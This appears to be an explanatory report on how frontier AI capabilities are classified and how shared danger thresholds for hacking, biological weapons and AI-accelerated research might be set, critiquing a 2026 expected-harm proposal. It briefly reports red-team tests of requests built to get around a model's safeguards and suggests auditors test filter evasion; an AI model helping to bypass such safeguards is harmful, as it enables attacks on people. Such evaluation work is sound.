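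Most of the 18 scales come from research on people. Zhou and colleagues dropped some human categories, such as working memory and processing speed, because they thought these reveal little about AI systems. The rest are convenient because people understand them, but skills that go together in a person may not go together in a model. For example, everyday knowledge is one scale, but Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture and 12% about Ethiopian culture. A single level for everyday knowledge would describe neither result. Leading models also solve very hard mathematics problems but still make mistakes when counting objects in a picture, so a model that does well at the upper levels of a human scale may still fail at the lower ones.

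The alternative is to derive the categories from statistics on how models' scores vary together. Researchers have done this, but the categories changed within months as new models arrived. Categories defined by people are more stable, which matters because a regulator can't rewrite its rules every few months.

One way to choose between categories is to keep those whose removal makes forecasts on new tasks worse, whether or not they match anything in human psychology. By that standard, the 18 scales are probably more than anyone needs, since Zhou and colleagues predicted almost as accurately with six. But all their tasks were ordinary text questions. Forecasting success at hacking or laboratory work might need a scale that no psychologist has proposed, such as how well a model recovers from its own errors over a hundred steps.

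### Validation before a regulator relies on a classification

The level of proof should depend on what the categories decide. If they only determine which tests a developer runs first, a moderately accurate profile is good enough, because later tests can correct its mistakes. If they determine whether a company may release a model, a regulator would need at least these results:

- **Repeatability.** Two teams, using different AI systems to rate the tasks, put the same model in the same class.
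- **Forecasts of dangerous proxies.** The classification predicts results on virology and hacking tests that played no part in building it, for models newer than any it was built on.
- **Stability under better elicitation.** The class doesn't change when testers add tools, computing or fine-tuning, or else the regulator classifies the model at its best.
- **Both kinds of error.** The developers of the classification publish how often it puts a dangerous system too low and a harmless one too high.

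The last of these is the hardest to obtain because there are so few frontier models. To show with 95% confidence that a classification misses fewer than one dangerous system in twenty, researchers would need to try it on 59 models known to be dangerous and find that it misses none. They don't have that many such models.

Counting tasks instead of models would give researchers many more forecasts to check. They could rate the 41 flaws in ExploitBench and the steps of the UK institute's simulated attacks by the abilities they demand, forecast which ones a new model will complete, and publish the forecasts before the developer runs the tests. Ten models would give 410 forecasts on ExploitBench, though results for the same flaw or the same model would not be independent. This would take little extra work. Once the questions have ratings, training a predictor for one model took Zhou and colleagues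 four seconds on a laptop processor, and developers run the dangerous-capability tests anyway.

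## A common danger threshold: the July 2026 proposal based on expected harm

Even a reliable way of classifying AI systems would not settle how much capability is too much. Each leading company sets that limit for itself, so a model that triggers extra safeguards at one company might trigger none at another. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum thresholds that all the companies could share and outsiders could check. The thresholds for hacking and biological weapons are based on expected harm, the average damage that a model would add each year, while those for AI research are based on the speed of AI progress.

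The July 2026 proposal warns that a company with vague thresholds can release models sooner while claiming to be as careful as its competitors, who then feel pressure to do the same. Anthropic has a related concern. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the precautions the company will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry, because Anthropic thinks the least careful developers would set the pace if it paused by itself.

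### The wording in force in late 2026

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to revise the framework, but it appears not to have done so yet. The Google DeepMind wording below comes from version 3.0 of its framework (September 2025), the version Anterola and colleagues used for their comparison.

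| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: builds working attacks on many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No threshold |
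| Biological and chemical weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering itself | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic training make and use known weapons. CB-2: replaces the scarce specialists needed for new ones |
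| AI research | Produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the rate of AI progress |

The thresholds for known biological weapons are the most alike, but they differ in precision. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's current policy states no baseline for known weapons, though for new ones it suggests a comparison with the best AI models of 2023.

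Anthropic's wording has also changed since version 3.2, which Anterola and colleagues used. CB-2 then covered weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, and it now covers weapons that could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. AI progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress seen without much help from AI to count as a doubling. Anterola and colleagues' comparison was therefore partly out of date when it appeared on 20 July.

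### Crossing one threshold but not another

OpenAI's hacking thresholds are based on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's is based on how much harm the model would add. Suppose a model can automate attacks on hardened targets, but the people who would misuse it already have tools that work just as well. The model would meet OpenAI's "High" definition but add little harm, so it would probably not meet Google DeepMind's threshold.

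OpenAI treated ability and harm as separate questions with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model was "Critical" for hacking. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met that threshold, but that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. OpenAI did not quantify the remaining harm in that announcement.

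Anterola and colleagues use an earlier pair of models to argue for a shared threshold. In April, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for hacking and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better on the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated network attack, but Anthropic had no hacking threshold to apply to it. Anthropic still restricted its model more tightly than OpenAI did, which weakens the example, but nobody outside the company had a rule for predicting or checking that decision.

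### Calculating expected harm

For each kind of attack, expected harm is the number of attempts per year (N), multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the damage from each success (h). The harm that AI adds is the total with AI minus the total without it, summed over all the kinds of attack:

added harm = Σ (N_AI × P_AI × h_AI − N_0 × P_0 × h_0)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at one kind of attack, and each success costs the victim $1 million. Without AI, 2% succeed, which costs $20 million. If a model raises the success rate to 3%, the cost is $30 million, so the model adds $10 million. If it also leads criminals to make 200 more attempts, the cost is $36 million and the model adds $16 million.

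The last step adjusts for how people can access the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 when the model runs on the developer's computers and anyone can use it through a public API. They assume a factor of 2 for published weights, which would turn the $10 million into $20 million. If vetting users reduced the factor to 0.01, the $10 million would become $100,000.

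### The cyber estimate

The calculation starts with the cost of cybercrime without AI, which Anterola and colleagues put at $500 billion a year. They take this figure from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who gave a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate is based on a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and worldwide spending on computer security. It includes the cost of defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. The $16.6 billion of losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 serves as a lower bound.

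Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. They then assume how many attempts a model like Mythos Preview would add to each kind, and how often those attempts would succeed. For phishing, the baseline is 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed, and each success causes $10,000 of harm. They assume AI adds 16 million attempts, of which 12% succeed, causing another $19.2 billion of harm. Across all ten kinds of attack, the estimated added harm is $67.9 billion a year if the public has access to the model.

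| Who can use the model | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with published weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through a public API | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through an API with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
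| The developer's staff only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these figures with $1 billion, a number from SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. That number applies to damage from a single incident, whereas their figures are annual totals, mostly from small crimes, so they treat the comparison as a rough guide. At the central estimate, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to bring the added harm below $1 billion.

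### Which inputs are measured

Only two important inputs come from outside evidence: the $500 billion baseline and a 60% success rate for attacks on large companies. The success rate comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, on a network with no defenders. Anterola and colleagues also estimated this rate by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, and got 8.4%. They acknowledge that they cannot explain the sevenfold difference.

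The proposal makes clear that its other inputs are its own assumptions. The numbers for the ten kinds of attack were chosen to add up to $500 billion, so the breakdown is not independent evidence about where the harm occurs.

| Change to the calculation | Added harm per year, public API |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| The model never completes the simulated attack | $49.9 billion |
| Defenders' use of AI cancels 75% of the harm from low-skill attacks | $30.7 billion |
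| Existing attackers also succeed more often | About $164 billion |

The last row comes from putting their inputs into the general formula above. Their own total counts only the attempts that AI adds, so it leaves out people who would have attacked anyway but succeed more often with AI. By that method, the $10 million in the invented example would count as zero.

The second row shows a more serious problem. A model that never completes the simulated attack still adds $49.9 billion, about fifty times the $1 billion reference. This is because almost three quarters of the central estimate comes from phishing, fraud and simple malware, and the assumptions about those crimes don't depend on how well the model does in the simulation. The calculation is therefore of little use for deciding where to set a threshold for advanced hacking.

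The four most sophisticated kinds of attack are the most destructive, but they add only $0.25 billion to the total because Anterola and colleagues assume that at most 1% of the added attempts succeed. If those attempts succeeded as often as today's attackers do, they would add $3.6 billion. The low rates were a reasonable guess for Mythos Preview, but they are harder to defend for Astra, which took control of a hardened operating system in OpenAI's tests.

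Decisions about release depend most on the exposure factors, which nobody has measured. Moving from a public API to vetted users cuts the estimated harm by a factor of about 200. The closest published figure comes from a test in which Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% that Astra did not refuse is more than five times the 1.5% target. But the two numbers are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's other safeguards may stop some of those requests and attackers who fail can try again.

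### The hacking threshold they propose

Anterola and colleagues recommend a threshold for hacking that does not depend on the dollar estimate. A model would cross the lowest level if it completed the whole 32-step attack with a budget of 100 million tokens. Higher levels would cover finding unknown flaws without help and breaking into hardened targets, but these levels have no numerical limits yet.

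The proposal would require the lower end of a standard confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky run. This doesn't work, because any success puts the lower end above zero, even one in a thousand attempts. If the lower end had to exceed 5% instead, a model would need 3 successes in 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 would then miss the threshold with the 2 successes that OpenAI reported, but cross it with the 3 that the UK institute later reported.

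A model can also miss the threshold by chance. If its true success rate were 5%, it would fail all ten attempts 60% of the time. But the lowest level is already out of date for the best models, since Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have captured a better-defended simulated network in every completed run.

### Why biology has no number

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but count casualties instead of dollars. They do not produce an estimate, because sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that there is no useful record of the inputs: how often people try, how often they succeed and how many people such attacks would kill. Researchers can correct a bad cyber estimate with better crime records, but they have no comparable records for checking a biological one.

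The July 2026 proposal divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the stages before it. If an attacker has several ways through a stage, only one has to work. Two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance of getting through, so counting only one route makes the attack look harder than it is.

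A future threshold would count the help a model gives with acquiring materials, preparing the weapon and delivering it, but not with planning, where models already do well. Concentrating on the hard stages makes sense because they have more room to improve. An 80% chance of success can be multiplied by at most 1.25, while a 1% chance can be multiplied by 100. Anterola and colleagues instead argue that more help at the easy stages leaves the overall chance of success unchanged. This contradicts their own formula, which multiplies the chances of success at each stage, so doubling any one of them doubles the overall chance.

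They found no biology test that covers a whole attack, still separates the best models and has been validated across several organisations. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest. The trials measured an improvement of 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Opus 4.5, but Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and had no error ranges, so these differences may be noise.

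If experts could supply estimates for each stage, a computer would combine them in many simulated scenarios. A model might cross the threshold if it doubled the chance of a successful attack in at least a tenth of those scenarios. This rule is cautious, but nobody can apply it yet.

### Measuring the speed of AI progress

For AI research, Anterola and colleagues don't try to estimate harm. A company would cross the threshold if its models improved at least five times as fast as their past trend over a period of at least three months, and AI was the cause. They measure improvement with ECI, an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks:

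rate = (new score − earlier score) / time between releases

They chose five times and three months to reconcile OpenAI's wording with Anthropic's. Three months at five times the normal rate produces 15 months of progress, a year more than usual. A year at twice the normal rate also produces one extra year of progress. The two match only if OpenAI's "several months" means three. If it means six, OpenAI's threshold requires two extra years of progress.

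Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points above a model released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of about 44 points a year, 2.7 times the rate of about 16 points a year between two earlier Claude models. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold. The calculation uses measured scores, but Anterola and colleagues read them off a chart, and Anthropic's choice of benchmarks differs from Epoch AI's.

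The rule's main weakness is that it ignores progress slower than five times the trend, however long it lasts. A company that improved its models at four times the normal rate for a year would gain three extra years of progress without crossing the threshold. A limit on the amount of extra progress, such as one year's worth, would catch both short bursts and long accelerations. It would also fit the available evidence better, since METR's November study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, which is well short of five times.

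The threshold is also backward-looking, because a model cannot have sped up the research that produced it. Fast progress may come from more chips or staff instead of AI. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking for these other causes, but argue that fast progress may justify precautions whatever its cause.

### Does expected harm suit unprecedented catastrophes?

Expected harm works best for frequent events with good records, such as card fraud. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare or new catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions or are very uncertain, and may give a broad range instead of a clear limit. They recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety, set with input from people outside the companies. They also want limits on harms that company frameworks mostly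 omit, such as large-scale discrimination.

Expected harm is an average, so it can also hide differences that people care about. A one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people has the same expected harm as 1,000 certain deaths a year. A government might reasonably spend far more to prevent the first, because a country may not recover from it. Regulators could address this by setting a separate limit on the probability of the worst outcomes, but they would still need to estimate that probability.

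These problems are a reason to use simpler triggers based on what a model can do. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra within days of the tests that prompted it, and paused any work on the model that fell short of its stricter security requirements. It did not have to estimate how many attackers there are or how much harm they might cause. Outsiders with access to a model can also repeat a capability test, but they cannot easily check a company's assumptions about criminals.

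A capability trigger still involves a judgement about acceptable risk, because somebody has to decide which ability is worrying enough. It also can't show whether a company should release a model to everyone, vetted users or nobody. It is therefore most sensible to use capability tests to decide when a model needs extra scrutiny, and harm estimates to compare ways of releasing it. Anterola and colleagues recommend something close to this for hacking. No law yet enforces a shared limit. SB 53, for example, penalises developers only for breaking their own rules.

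Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another kind of common limit in November 2026. Developers would agree not to pass a certain level of general ability until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. He suggested basing the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, so Anthropic's models would look closer to the limit. Measuring prediction per character would fix that. But like the loss forecasts that developers make before training, perplexity would not show which dangerous skills a model has.

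### Data that could replace the assumptions

| Input | What the estimate uses now | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts and losses for each kind of cyber attack | Numbers chosen to total $500 billion | Surveys of victims, records of breaches and ransom payments, insurance claims |
| Success with AI's help | One simulation and assumptions | Tests on defended networks, incident reports that record how attackers used AI |
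| Exposure under different kinds of release | Assumptions | Measured rates of false identities accepted, safeguards bypassed, accounts stolen and weights stolen |
| Benefits to defenders | Zero | Trials of how much AI speeds up finding and fixing flaws |
| Stages of a biological attack | No numbers | Structured estimates from specialists in weapons, biosecurity and defence |

Measuring safeguards should probably come first, because the exposure factors determine which kinds of release look acceptable and companies could start measuring them now. An auditor could apply for restricted access under false identities. If the company rejected 199 independent applications in a row, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of similar applications would succeed. The auditor would also have to test stolen accounts and attempts to get around the filters, because attackers would not rely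 on false identities alone.

Incident records will take longer, though the EU's AI Act and SB 53 both require some reporting. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, calls for common reporting rules. The reports would need to include failed attacks as well as successful ones. Without the failures, researchers could measure the damage but couldn't tell whether AI had raised the success rate or only the number of attempts.

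In biology, a consortium led by the research group FAR.AI is working on ways to estimate risk for the EU. Its experts will have to judge events that have never happened, but researchers can test their judgement on related questions whose answers can be checked. For example, researchers could ask the experts to predict the results of laboratory trials before the trials begin, then give more weight to those whose predictions were accurate.
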